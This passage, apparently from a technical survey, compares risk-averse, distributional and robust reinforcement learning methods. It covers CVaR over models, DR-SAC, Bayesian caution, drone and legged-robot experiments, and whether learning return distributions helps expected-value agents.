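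Coache and Jaimungal trained an actor-critic agent with this objective on portfolio allocation. In finance, a designer usually has historical returns that vary widely, so the variance restriction is less limiting than in a deterministic simulator.

### Caution about models

The methods above treat ordinary bad luck and an incorrect model with the same machinery. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separated them. The designer specifies a distribution over possible transition models. Within each model the agent averages over outcomes in the usual way, and it applies a cautious risk measure only across the models:

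Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × risk over models p of { mean of Q(S′, A′) when S′ follows p }

Suppose the crash probability on the short road is equally likely to be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04. The road's mean return under these five models is 10, 8.9, 7.8, 6.7 or 5.6. CVaR over models at α = 0.2 is the lowest of these means, 5.6, so the agent takes the short road. An agent that applied CVaR to returns at the same level would score the short road at −1 and avoid it. The first agent is risk-neutral when the crash probability is known and averse only to uncertainty about that probability. If the designer replaces 0.04 with 0.06, the worst model has a mean of 3.4, and the first agent also takes the long road.

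Queeney and Benosman proved that, for any coherent distortion risk measure, the method is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an adversary reweights the models separately for each state and action. In practice, however, the agent never has to search for the worst case. It also needs only one training environment, because it creates the other models by altering the transitions that it has observed. If the state moved from s to s′, an altered model moves it to

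s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 for each coordinate. A robot joint that turned by 10 degrees might therefore have turned by anything from 8 to 12. One update of the critic has four steps:

1. Draw a stored transition and five random values of x, which give five altered next states.
2. Compute the usual target, r + γQ, for each of them.
3. Sort the five targets from worst to best.
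4. Train the critic on their weighted average.

For Wang's measure at the level Queeney and Benosman used, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. All five targets start from the same observed transition, so their order depends mostly on x rather than on the environment's own randomness.

This procedure works even in a deterministic simulator, where a CVaR agent has nothing to reweight. It can also produce next states that never occurred in training, so the critic has to extrapolate their values. An altered state would affect the target even if it were physically impossible.

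The critic stores one mean value for each state and action. A second critic does the same for safety costs, because the tasks also limit the agent's unsafe behaviour. The method is therefore an expected-value learner that is robust to changes, like the fourth agent in the comparison at the start.

### A test against other robust learners

Queeney and Benosman used five tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk and run. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with up to 1 point of reward per step. A policy counted as safe if it broke a rule, such as a limit on joint speed, in an average of at most 100 of those steps. After training policies for a million steps with five random seeds, they varied one physical property of each system: the pole's length from 0.75 to 1.25 (nominally 1), the two-legged robot's torso length from 0.1 to 0.5 (nominally 0.3),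 and the four-legged robot's torso density from 500 to 1,500 (nominally 1,000).

Every method used the same algorithm to update its policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the kind of robustness. Standard safe learning (first row) has no added robustness. Domain randomisation trains the agent in many simulated environments with different physical properties and maximises the average result. In the adversarial method, an opponent trained to cause unsafe behaviour takes over the agent's actions 5% of the time during training.

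| Method | Safe policies | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered models, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered models, Wang's measure | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same property as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Rewards and costs are relative to standard safe learning, averaged over all tasks and test environments.

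The agent in the second row, which averages over the altered models without any risk aversion, already gains 23 of the 29 percentage points in safety. Wang's measure adds the other 6. Most of the protection therefore comes from training on varied transitions, and a smaller part from weighting the bad ones more heavily. Comparing only the first and third rows would have made the whole gain look like an effect of risk aversion.

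Domain randomisation achieved the highest reward of all when the designer had guessed correctly what would change, even though its training range covered only the middle half of the test range. When it varied the pole's mass instead of its length, or the friction of the ground instead of the robot's torso, it was barely better than no protection. Altering the transitions required no such guess, but the designer still had to choose the size of the alterations. In a separate comparison on two of the tasks, larger alterations made the agent safer but lowered its reward, and Queeney and Benosman chose the 20% limit as a good balance.

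The adversary produced the highest share of safe policies overall because of its results on the four-legged robot, but the altered models were safer on the other three tasks. During training, the adversary deliberately causes unsafe behaviour while the agent collects data, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. The adversary in this test used mean values, whereas Minimax DSAC (2020) combines an adversary policy with a learned return distribution.

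### Doubt that shrinks with data

Queeney and Benosman's method keeps the range of models fixed however long the agent trains, which suits a designer who expects the environment to change after training. If the environment will stay the same and the agent only lacks data, its uncertainty should shrink as it learns. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution over models, updates it with every observation, and can apply CVaR to the updated distribution, called the posterior.

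Suppose the agent initially considers every crash probability on the short road equally likely, and knows that the penalty for a crash is 100. The table shows the result of applying CVaR at α = 0.1 to its posterior after different amounts of experience.

| Trips | Crashes | Average of the highest tenth of crash probabilities | Score of the short road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.032 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.065 | 2.9 |
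| 1,000 | 20 | 0.030 | 6.7 |

After 100 trips with two crashes, the agent takes the long road because it always gives 5. After 1,000 trips with the same share of crashes, it has enough evidence to take the short road. As the data grow, the short road's score approaches its true mean of 7.8, and the agent's caution disappears.

After 100 trips without a crash, the Bayesian agent still assigns some probability to a crash, unlike an agent that applies CVaR to the observed returns. At α = 0.01, the Bayesian agent's score for the short road falls to 4.1, so the agent takes the long road.

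The posterior describes only the environment that produced the data. If the crash probability is 0.02 in the simulator and 0.06 in the real environment, more simulated trips only make the agent more confident in the wrong number. After 1,000 simulated trips, it takes the short road and averages 3.4, while a less experienced agent with two crashes in 100 trips would have taken the long road, which is the better choice in the real environment. Caution based on the posterior guards against epistemic uncertainty, but more training data cannot reveal a change that happens after training. Queeney and Benosman make the same distinction when they call the uncertainty in their method irreducible.

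### Robust agents that keep only a mean

An agent can also solve the robust Bellman equation directly, using mean values and an explicit uncertainty set. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for SAC. Its uncertainty set is defined separately for each state and action, and contains all next-state distributions within a Kullback-Leibler divergence δ of the nominal one. The agent learns only from a fixed dataset.

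Searching through all these distributions is impossible in a continuous state space, but duality reduces the search to a single number β. The worst-case mean of the next state's value V(S′) is

the highest value over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[exp(−βV(S′))] − δ/β },

where the expectation uses only the nominal probabilities. (Cui and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has β.) The first term is the entropic risk measure with caution β. The whole expression is the entropic value at risk with −log α = δ, applied again at every step. DR-SAC is therefore also a nested risk-averse agent, although it never represents the distribution of the whole return. It needs only the spread of mean values over the next states.

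The agent switches from the short road to the long one when the radius δ exceeds about 0.012. At that radius, the crash probability can again reach 4.5%.

The best β differs between states and actions, and finding it separately for each pair is slow, so Cui and colleagues train a single function that outputs β for any pair. They report that this cuts training time by more than 80% compared with robust fitted Q-iteration, an earlier robust algorithm for continuous states that uses total variation instead.

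The other obstacle is that a dataset normally contains only one next state for each state and action. With a single sample, the expectation has only one term, and the formula becomes V(s′) − δ/β. This rises toward V(s′), the ordinary value, as β grows without limit, so maximizing over β removes the robustness. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates new samples resembling its training data, to produce several plausible next states.

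The quality of the protection then depends on this network. In a deterministic environment, a Kullback-Leibler ball contains only the nominal transitions, so any extra caution has to come from the spread that the generator adds. This spread may have little to do with the changes the agent will face.

On five continuous control tasks with common perturbations, DR-SAC achieved up to 9.8 times the average reward of SAC. This is the largest ratio, and a ratio can be large simply because the baseline's reward is close to zero. Still, this result and the 80% of safe policies in Queeney and Benosman's test show that an agent can become much more robust without a distributional critic.

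These numbers cannot show whether a return distribution would add anything to an agent that is already robust. The penalised TQC agent and DR-SAC both have SAC as a baseline, but the first learned by interacting with a simulator and the second from a fixed dataset. Queeney and Benosman changed other physical properties and also scored safety, and none of their baselines learned a return distribution. The mass experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because SAC is itself somewhat robust. Its bonus for random actions makes it equivalent to a robust agent for certain kinds of change, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* cites this result as the reason for choosing SAC as a baseline. The penalised distributional agent did better than SAC in that experiment, but the researchers could try up to six values of λ, while SAC has no uncertainty set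 to adjust. A fairer comparison would use a mean-value agent such as DR-SAC on the same robots, with δ chosen as carefully as λ.

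## Do risk-averse distributional agents hold up better in perturbed environments?

Risk-averse distributional agents with no explicit uncertainty set have usually crashed or fallen less often than their baselines when the environment changed. The evidence, from real and simulated robots, is patchy. Some researchers changed the motors, the load or the obstacles, but others only drew new layouts from the generator used in training. In several experiments, the risk-averse agent and its baseline also differed in ways other than risk aversion.

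### The same learner with and without caution

*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* isolates the effect of risk aversion by keeping the distributional learner, SDPG, the same and changing only its risk level. The researchers trained policies at several CVaR levels, with five random seeds, on the simulated walking tasks BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They evaluated the policies over 1,000 episodes with Gaussian noise added to the motor commands at four strengths, including zero. They did not change the robots' mass, friction or rewards, and did not test the policies on physical robots.

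Risk aversion helped on all three tasks, but the best α differed between them (α = 1 is again the risk-neutral mean). On BipedalWalker, every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral one at every noise strength. On HalfCheetah, the best policy had α = 0.9, so its actor averaged the lowest 45 of 51 sampled returns. On Walker2d, the best policy had α = 0.5 and used the lowest 25. The paper gives curves and short descriptions but no table of scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

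The winning policies also led without noise, so part of their advantage may come from better training rather than lower sensitivity to noise, although the researchers describe performance during training as similar for all agents. Ignoring the highest few samples may have helped by counteracting the critic's tendency to overestimate returns, which is also why TQC drops its highest quantiles.

It is also unclear what randomness in returns these critics could have learned. During training, the agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its actions, but this noise does not enter the return distribution. The critic receives the executed action, noise included, and its target uses the actor's noise-free actions for later steps. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action then has exactly one true return, so a perfect critic's CVaR would again equal the mean. BipedalWalker has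 some real randomness, because each episode has new uneven ground that the robot sees only in part. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have no such randomness once an episode has begun, so any spread in their critics' outputs came from imperfect learning.

That spread could still have been useful. A network tends to blend the outcomes of very similar actions, so its outputs may spread out most where a small error in the action greatly changes the outcome. An actor that avoids such situations would also cope better with noisy motors. But the experiment does not show whether this or better training explains the result.

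Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) provide clearer evidence in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*. They trained an IQN agent to steer a 27.5-gram Crazyflie drone to a goal among obstacles. The drone's four lasers point forward, back, left and right, so it detects only part of its surroundings. They trained the agent in a two-dimensional simulator that treated the drone as a single point that followed every velocity command instantly. The real flights had real dynamics, as well as artificial trees, boards and cylinders that the agent had not encountered in simulation. They flew the agent with α fixed at 1 and at 0.1, and with a version that adjusts α during the flight.

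| Agent | Crashes in 15 flights | Mean time, environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, α = 1 | 5 | 10.1 s | 12.5 s | No successful flight |
| IQN, α = 0.1 | 0 | 14.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.5 s |
| IQN, adjustable α | 0 | 12.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.0 s |

The first two agents use the same kind of learned distribution but differ in caution, so the five crashes are direct evidence that caution helped in a changed environment. But the sample is small, and three of the crashes happened in the same environment. Caution also did not help when the researchers added a U-shaped obstacle, and all the agents got stuck in its corner.

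On a walking robot, the result depended on what counts as success. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave the policy-gradient method PPO a critic that learns quantiles, and used Wang's measure to turn the quantiles into a score. As in RC-DSAC, the policy takes the risk setting as an input. They transferred the policy from a simulator to ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and commanded it to walk up two steps. The paper reports percentages, and these match eight tries per setting at the lower step and seven at the higher one. (Its text gives the two numbers the other way round.)

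| Step height | Risk setting | Refused | Tried and failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Averse | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Averse | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

No setting got the robot up the 41 cm step, so not trying was the sensible choice, and the cautious setting reduced the failed attempts from seven to one. On the 27 cm step, the risk-seeking setting had the most successes and the fewest failures. A cautious policy is safer when the task is too hard for the robot, but it can do worse than a risk-seeking one when the task is feasible and a hesitant attempt is likely to fail.

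### New layouts, with an expected-value agent in the comparison

None of these three tests included an expected-value learner, so they cannot show whether learning the distribution helped. Two simulated navigation studies did include one. Choi and colleagues compared RC-DSAC with SAC, training in 500 generated environments and testing for ten episodes in each of 50 new ones. In the "narrow" setting the robot could see obstacles only ahead of it, and in the "sparse" setting it could see in all directions but with a tenth of the readings. Liu and colleagues compared IQN with DQN in 100 random layouts for each of three numbers of obstacles. The table shows collisions per episode for the first study and, for the second, the share of flights with 12 obstacles that ended in a collision.

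| Agent | Choi, narrow | Choi, sparse | Liu, 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value (SAC or DQN) | 1.76 | 1.62 | 39% |
| Distributional, α = 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Distributional, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 28% |
| Distributional, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 25% |
| Distributional, α = 0.1 | not tested | not tested | 17% |

Risk aversion reduced collisions in both studies, but learning the return distribution without risk aversion (α = 1) helped only the ground robot. At α = 1, the robot's agent already achieved about half of the reduction seen at α = 0.5 in the narrow setting and 80% of it in the sparse setting. The drone's distributional agent did no better than DQN at α = 1, so the whole gain for the drone came from risk aversion.

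However, the ground robot's result depends on how α is chosen during training. The RC-DSAC figures above are for the "resampling" variant, which draws a new α at every update. The "stored" variant had 1.59 and 1.00 collisions at α = 1, so it was hardly better than SAC in the narrow setting. Each RC-DSAC figure also comes from a single trained network. With 500 test episodes, chance variation between episodes accounts for only about 0.1 collisions, but results could vary more between training runs.

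Schneider and colleagues also found no gain from the distribution alone. In simulation, their distributional PPO acting on the mean averaged a return of 27.6, compared with 27.9 for ordinary PPO, over ten trained policies each. They had not tuned the distributional version's settings, whereas PPO's came from extensive earlier work.

The critics in the two navigation studies had more uncertainty in the return to learn than those of the simulated walkers, because an obstacle outside the robot's view makes the return uncertain to the robot even if the simulator's physics is deterministic. CVaR then gives extra weight to cases where something is hidden behind a corner. But these tests used new layouts of a familiar kind of environment. Choi and colleagues used the same generator for training and testing, and the drone had trained with up to 12 obstacles.

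A designer could also keep the expected-value learner and penalise accidents more. Choi and colleagues trained such an agent with an adjustable collision penalty. Doubling the penalty lowered collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 in the sparse setting but only from 1.60 to 1.58 in the narrow one, and the cautious RC-DSAC agents had fewer in both. Schneider and colleagues similarly scaled the reward for following the commanded speed. At a scale of zero, which they meant as the most cautious setting, the robot learned to stand still. Their distributional agent achieved higher returns than the reward-scaled agent across the risk settings, but they trained only one network for each method in that comparison.

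### An office course

Choi and colleagues then ran each trained agent on a real robot along a 53.7-metre office course, once in each direction. SAC had three collisions on the way out and two on the way back. The cautious agents, four settings of RC-DSAC and four of the earlier DSAC, together had two collisions in 16 runs.

This test involves a real change, from a simulator to an office with depth cameras, and the gap is large for so few runs. But nobody ran RC-DSAC at α = 1 in the office, so the test cannot separate the effect of learning a distribution from the effect of risk aversion. In simulation, RC-DSAC at α = 1 already achieved a good part of the improvement over SAC. The office result is therefore evidence only for the combination of the two.

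### Heavy loads, pushes and drops

The largest gains under changed dynamics come from a simulated Aliengo, a four-legged robot of about 21 kg. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained it with PPO, a quantile critic and CVaR at α = 0.5, varying the mass of its body by at most 1 kg. In the tests, the robot carried a rolling 2 kg ball or a 4.5 kg robot arm, and in some runs it was also pushed with a force of 100 newtons. In another test, it walked off a high platform.

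The experiments compared the cautious agent with three expected-value agents: ordinary PPO, PPO trained with a wider range of randomised physics, and RMA, in which a student network learns to infer hidden properties of the environment. For the loads, the table gives the average time before a fall as a share of the full episode, and for the platform, the share of successful landings.

| Test | PPO | PPO, wider randomisation | RMA | Cautious agent |
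|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball, flat ground | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Fixed arm, flat ground | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Moving arm, flat ground | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Fixed arm, rough ground with pushes | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 40 cm platform | 14% | 21% | 44% | 93% |
| 45 cm platform | 14% | 14% | 21% | 31% |

The cautious agent did best in every test, but its lead shrank much more than slightly when conditions became harder. Raising the platform by 5 cm lowered its success rate by 62 percentage points, while PPO's barely changed because it was already so low. PPO would rank as the most robust agent if we compared only these drops, even though the cautious agent landed twice as often as PPO at 45 cm.

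It is hard to attribute the gains to caution, because the cautious agent differs from ordinary PPO in up to three ways. It has a distributional critic, it maximises CVaR, and its reward function contains rare penalties. When the robot's tilt, joint speed, joint acceleration or torque exceeds a threshold, the simulator subtracts between 20 and 150 points with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Shi and colleagues added these penalties to create a tail of low returns for the critic to learn while barely changing the mean. They present the penalties as part of their own method and don't mention them for the baselines.

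The penalties themselves probably had little effect. If the robot exceeded all five thresholds at once, the average penalty would be (20 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 150) / 10,000 = 0.047 points per step. CVaR at α = 0.5 can at most double the weight of any outcome, so with accurate quantiles the penalties would count for at most 0.094 points per step, while the reward for following the commanded speed is worth up to 5.

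Other sources of randomness in training probably mattered more. The simulator varied the friction, the robot's mass and the terrain, and gave the robot sudden pushes. The robot does not measure its mass or the friction directly, so the critic learns their variation as part of the return distribution. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore also prepares for unfavourable values of both. This argument covers only values that occur in training. A load of 4.5 kg is far outside that range, so the CVaR bound does not guarantee the good result with the fixed arm.

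Shi and colleagues had already trained the same distributional agent with α = 1 for another experiment, so they could easily have included it in the load and platform comparisons, but the published results omit it. They also tested the cautious policy on the physical Aliengo. Photographs show the robot recovering from a push and from a missed step, but the paper does not report how many trials succeeded or failed.

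### A study where CVaR does not act on the return

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals while avoiding ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. Their agent learns quantiles of its future costs but chooses actions by the mean of those quantiles. It applies CVaR to a separate cost, for safety violations in a batch of stored experience, and adds a penalty to the training loss if this CVaR is above a limit.

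Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 239 goals with ordinary quantile learning, 329 with a penalty on the average violation cost, and 448 with a penalty on CVaR. The paper lists these as "normalized" success rates of 50%, 75% and 100%. The rates roughly match each agent's goals divided by the highest total, so 100% does not mean that the robot never failed. The average violation cost was 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the agents that reached more goals were not measurably safer.

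As printed, the CVaR penalty depends only on the stored costs and not on the network's parameters, so gradient descent could not use it, and the penalty would only scale down the rest of the loss slightly. The results for the two CVaR levels are identical in every column, which is consistent with this. The difference between 329 and 448 goals would then need another explanation, such as variation between training runs. The experiment also did not test a changed environment, because the positions of obstacles and goals were random in both training and testing.

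### The comparisons that are missing

The table sorts the experiments by the four agents from the two-road example to show which comparisons exist. The last column includes only agents that received robustness training beyond what every agent in the study had.

| Experiment | Environment changed? | Expected-value | Distributional, risk-neutral | Distributional, risk-averse | Expected-value, trained for robustness |
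|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, motor noise | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated layouts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Liu and colleagues, real flights | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Choi and colleagues, simulated layouts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Choi and colleagues, office robot | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
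| Shi and colleagues, loads and platforms | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Schneider and colleagues, simulated terrain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Schneider and colleagues, real steps | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Enwerem and colleagues, simulated layouts | No | – | Yes | – | – |

No row in the table is complete. The first three agents appear together in tests where the environment did not change, but almost every test that changed it lacks either the expected-value agent or the risk-neutral distributional agent. The exception is the mass experiment with the penalised TQC agent. It included all three under changed dynamics, but its score came from an explicit uncertainty set.

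Only Shi and colleagues provide entries for the last column. Their wider randomisation was often no better than plain PPO, and with the rolling ball it was much worse. In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, by contrast, domain randomisation raised the reward when it varied the right property. A cautious distributional agent may well beat a robust agent that works poorly, so the comparison needs to include a robust agent that works well on the same task.

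### What caution costs

The drone study shows the downside of caution most clearly because it records how each flight ended. Each simulated flight was limited to 20 seconds. The table gives the outcomes with 12 obstacles. Timeouts are flights that ended without reaching the goal or colliding.

| Risk level | Reached goal | Collision | Timeout | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.05 s |
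| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.46 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.23 s |
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.52 s |
| Adjustable α | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.76 s |

Moderate caution at α = 0.5 prevented 13 collisions per 100 flights, raised the success rate and added less than a second and a half to the flight time. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.1 prevented another eight collisions per 100 flights, but eight fewer flights succeeded. At α = 0.1, the drone reached its goal about as often as at α = 1, so the caution had mostly turned collisions into timeouts. This is an improvement if a crash destroys the drone, but not if the delivery has to arrive on time. On the real drone, α = 0.1 made successful flights 42% longer in the first environment and 33% longer in the second.

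The effect of risk aversion on the ground robot's reward depended on what the robot could see. In the narrow setting, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 reduced the average reward from 459 to 404. In the sparse setting, the reward rose from 505 at α = 1 to 512 at α = 0.5, then fell to 488 at α = 0.25. The reward function penalizes both time and collisions, so a little caution can raise the reward by preventing collisions. In the office, DSAC at α = 0.25 had no collisions but took 141 and 128 seconds for the two directions, compared with 115 and 111 for SAC.

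In Schneider and colleagues' simulations of walking robots, the return generally increased with risk aversion. The cautious policies followed the speed command less closely, but fewer of their episodes ended early. A robot that falls loses the rewards for the rest of the episode, so avoiding falls also raises the mean return. The CVaR variant of their method performed worst, possibly because CVaR ignores the upper part of the return distribution and makes training less stable. This result comes from a single training run per variant.

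Average scores can hide tasks that a cautious policy cannot complete. Schneider and colleagues steered the simulated robot along an obstacle course with steep stairs, a 55 cm barrier and an 85 cm pit. The cautious policy descended the stairs safely on every attempt, while the risk-seeking policy usually fell. But the cautious policy did not cross the barrier or step into the pit, while the risk-seeking policy crossed the barrier in most cases. To get the robot past the barrier, an operator would have had to switch caution off or find another route.

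### How researchers chose the risk level

The best α differs between tasks and within a single task. On the walking robots, it was 0.9 for HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Walker2d. For the drone, the fixed level with the highest success rate was 0.25 with 2 obstacles, 0.1 with 6 and 0.25 with 12. For the ground robot, the CVaR level with the fewest collisions was 0.5 in the narrow setting and 0.25 in the sparse one.

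In each of these cases, the best risk level was chosen using the same tests that measure its success, so its score is too optimistic an estimate of what a user would get. The researchers also reported the other levels, but someone deploying a robot has to choose one before the environment changes. A user who had picked α = 0.1 for the drone because it was best with 6 obstacles would have had a success rate of 59% with 12, only two percentage points above the risk-neutral agent. With 100 flights per level, a difference that small could easily be chance.

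Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for all their load and platform tests, which avoids selecting the best α separately for each test, but they do not explain how they chose this value. None of the studies derived α from an expected size of change, although the link between CVaR and an adversary's budget would allow it. A fairer test would choose α on one set of perturbations, such as different loads, and report the results on another, such as different slopes or weaker motors.

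Another option is to let the agent adjust α while it acts. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the drone measures the spread of the lower half of its learned return distribution at every step:

V = (2/N) × Σ (quantile − median)², summed over the lowest N/2 quantiles.

When V rises, the drone lowers α, and when V falls, the drone raises it again. The published rule updates two weights by the change in V at each step. Since these changes add up to the total change since take-off, the rule simplifies to a fixed formula:

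α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(V − c)),

where c is a constant set by the starting values. If V is 3 below c, α is about 0.96 and the drone is nearly risk-neutral. If V is 3 above c, α is about 0.14. In one recorded simulation, the drone flew at full speed for the first two seconds, became cautious among the obstacles and sped up again near the goal.

With 12 obstacles, this agent had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions, and it was faster than the agent with a fixed α of 0.1. The designer still has to make choices, such as the size of the updates. Doubling all the rewards would multiply V by four and make the drone more cautious, unless the designer also adjusted that size. Liu and colleagues set it in advance and say this could be improved.

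Shi and colleagues also switch the risk level, but use a simpler signal, the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles. The robot uses the cautious policy (α = 0.5) when this gap is large and the risk-neutral policy otherwise. The gap grew when the robot stepped off a platform or crossed obstacles. On a simulated track with both easy and difficult ground, the switching controller had higher returns than the fixed policies at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

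Both methods respond to situations that the critic learned to identify as uncertain during training. A change absent from training, such as a weaker motor, may not widen the learned distribution, so the agent could remain risk-neutral even when caution would help.

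## Does learning the distribution help an agent that still maximises the average?

In the navigation tests, learning the return distribution without acting cautiously on it helped the ground robot but not the drone. It is unclear why it should help, because a risk-neutral distributional agent acts only on the mean of the distribution it learns. C51 works this way and set new records on Atari games, but Bellemare and colleagues called their evidence for the importance of the distribution "anecdotal". Later theoretical work showed that in simple settings learning the distribution makes no difference to such an agent.

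### Two learners with the same mean

*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) considers an expected-value learner and a distributional learner that receive the same transitions in the same order. Their learning rules are expectation-equivalent if the mean of the learned distribution always equals the expected-value learner's estimate, provided the two start equal.

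Suppose both learners already have the correct estimate for the short road, and the next trip ends in a crash. With a step size of 0.1, the distributional learner keeps 90% of its old distribution and puts the other 10% on −100. The crash probability becomes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118, so the new mean is

0.882 × 10 − 0.118 × 100 = −2.98.

The expected-value learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 7.8 to −100, which gives

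7.8 + 0.1 × (−100 − 7.8) = −2.98.

Lyle and colleagues proved that this holds after every update if the learners use a table with a separate entry for each state and action. It also holds with C51's projection onto fixed atoms, because splitting a return between two neighbouring atoms preserves its mean. In the earlier example, 0.55 × 2.8 + 0.45 × 3.2 is again 2.98. But the atoms must cover every possible return. With C51's Atari range, the estimated mean of the short road would be 9.6 instead of 7.8.

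The equivalence extends to some linear learners, which describe each state by a list of features and predict with weighted sums of them. It holds when the distributional version predicts cumulative probabilities at equally spaced atoms and minimises the squared Cramér distance.

In these settings, learning the distribution can't reduce the variance of the estimated means or help the agent identify the best action. It also can't make the agent more robust, because two agents with the same means choose the same actions, apart from ties, and so do equally well in every perturbed environment.

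### Where the learners part

The equivalence can fail even in a table if the learner adjusts each atom's probability directly instead of the cumulative probabilities. It can also fail with a nonlinear network. C51 has both features. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

To show what the softmax changes, the table compares two starting estimates with the same mean. The atoms are 0, 5 and 10, the target puts all its probability on 10, and the step size of 0.1 applies directly to the softmax's inputs.

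| Current estimate | Mean | New mean, expected-value learner | New mean, softmax and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% at 5, 1% each at 0 and 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.006 |
| Almost 50% each at 0 and 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

The expected-value learner moves equally far in both cases. The softmax learner moves more than 40 times as far in the second case, where it already assigned a high probability to a return of 10. The shape of the distribution therefore affects how the mean changes during training, even though the agent does not use the shape to choose actions. The theory does not imply that this effect is an improvement.

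Lyle and colleagues tested the theory on small control problems. On a 12-by-12 grid, a distributional learner that adjusted cumulative probabilities performed identically to ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random seed. A learner that adjusted individual probabilities did better than Q-learning on some seeds and worse on others.

They then used CartPole and Acrobot, first with fixed features and linear predictions before the softmax. The expected-value learner learned faster than the C51 version on both tasks. It could still do CartPole with 80 features instead of 624, while the distributional learners performed poorly with few features.

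When a two-layer neural network learned its own features, the order reversed and C51 generally did better than DQN, although both ended up at the same score. A third learner, S51, also predicted a distribution but had no softmax and used the Cramér distance as its loss. It struggled to match C51 on CartPole and did far worse than C51 on Acrobot, so predicting a distribution was not enough to produce C51's gain. Lyle and colleagues attribute the benefit to better learning in the network's earlier layers and to the softmax. Their theory covers the kind of distribution C51 learns but not quantile methods.

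### Three explanations for better learning

One explanation is that predicting a distribution gives the network richer features. A network that predicts only means can treat the short road and a road that always returns 7.8 as the same. A distributional network has to tell them apart, so its earlier layers need to detect signs of a possible crash.

These features would be useful if the agent kept learning after crashes became more frequent. But a frozen policy still compares the means it learned in training, so it would take the short road in the same situations as before. Richer features should therefore improve training and perhaps speed up relearning, but they should improve behaviour right after a change only if they also happen to describe the new states well.

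Another possible cause is the loss function. C51 uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifying inputs into categories, while DQN predicts the return as a number by regression. Lyle and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Imani and White in which regression was more accurate with a distributional loss than with squared error, even with fixed features.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) applies this idea by training value functions through classification, with experiments that include Atari games, chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation. A learner can use such a loss without modelling the randomness of returns. For example, it can compute a single mean target of 2.98, spread it over neighbouring atoms and train on the resulting probabilities. Adding an agent of this kind to the four in the earlier comparison would help separate the effect of C51's loss from that of its return distribution. If the new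 agent did as well as C51 after the environment changed, C51's performance could not be credited to the distribution itself. Even if the loss makes the estimated mean more accurate, that mean is still for the nominal environment used in training.

Quantile methods may instead benefit because rare extreme targets disturb their estimates much less than ordinary estimates. At a step size of 0.1, a target of −1,000 pulls an ordinary estimate of 7.8 down by about 101. With the plain quantile loss, each quantile moves by at most 0.1, however bad the target is.

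*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) compares a learner that estimates means with one that estimates 128 quantiles on nine small tabular problems. It measures each learner's error in the mean after 1,000 updates, for a range of learning rates. The quantile learner could be more accurate even without a neural network. The mean learner was very accurate in deterministic environments, because it could use a learning rate of 1 and copy each correct target. The better choice therefore depends partly on how random the environment is.

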